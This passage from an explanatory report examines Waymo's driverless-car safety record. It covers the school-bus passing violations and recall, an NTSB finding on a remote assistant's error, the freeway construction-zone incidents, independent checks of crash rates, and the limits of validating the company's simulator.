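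The fault was probably too common for simulation to have missed it by chance. Waymo knew of 12 citations for it between 25 September and 14 November. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reported that Waymo was driving 2 million miles a week, which works out to one citation per 1.2 million miles. At that rate, about 3.6 million miles of realistic random simulation would have had a 95% chance of including at least one case, and Waymo reports tens of billions of simulated miles. More likely, the simulated bus encounters differed from real ones or the Critic did not mark the early start as a fault, but the public documents don't show which.

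Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, but the violations continued. The Austin school district counted five violations since 5 November in a memo of 20 November, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. Some of these may have involved cars that had not yet been updated. In early December the district provided seven buses and a parking lot so that Waymo could test two of its cars.

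A violation on 12 January 2026 had another cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings from the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The car stopped for the bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past, as did five other vehicles. A test of the policy alone would leave out the assistant, who was part of the closed loop on the road.

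In November 2026 the regulator opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the update had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the update. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. Both statements can be true if the problem continued after the first update and later fixes solved it.

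Something similar happened with freeway construction zones. Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026 and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. It returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into a construction zone (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Six days later, California barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways.

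### What outsiders have checked

Outsiders have been able to check Waymo's crash rates better than most of its other claims. In December 2025 the company claimed that its cars had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the cities where it operates. NPR notes that analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that Waymo's cars are safer. The Los Angeles Times analysed federal data in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling.

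These figures reflect everything Waymo does, so they don't show how much the simulator or the retraining contributed. They also leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't end in a crash. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault, so it would not have appeared in the crash rate. Evidence for it came from bus cameras that the school districts control.

One widely quoted comparison between a Waymo car and a human driver depends on a model. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a parked vehicle in Santa Monica. Waymo stated that its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that an attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). The second figure comes from a model that Waymo describes as peer-reviewed. But the comparison puts the human in the same situation,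 so it doesn't test whether a careful driver near a school would have been going more slowly. The regulator's investigation covers the car's speed and behaviour in school zones.

Companies' claims about their simulators have not been independently checked. Waabi gives its simulator a realism score of 99.7%, based on its own comparison of paired real and simulated drives, and Waymo cites internal benchmarks. Even with an average that high, a simulator could be badly wrong in emergencies, which make up a tiny part of driving. A more useful test would follow the GoMentum study by choosing simulated passes as well as failures, having an outside body run them on a track, and publishing how many of each recur.
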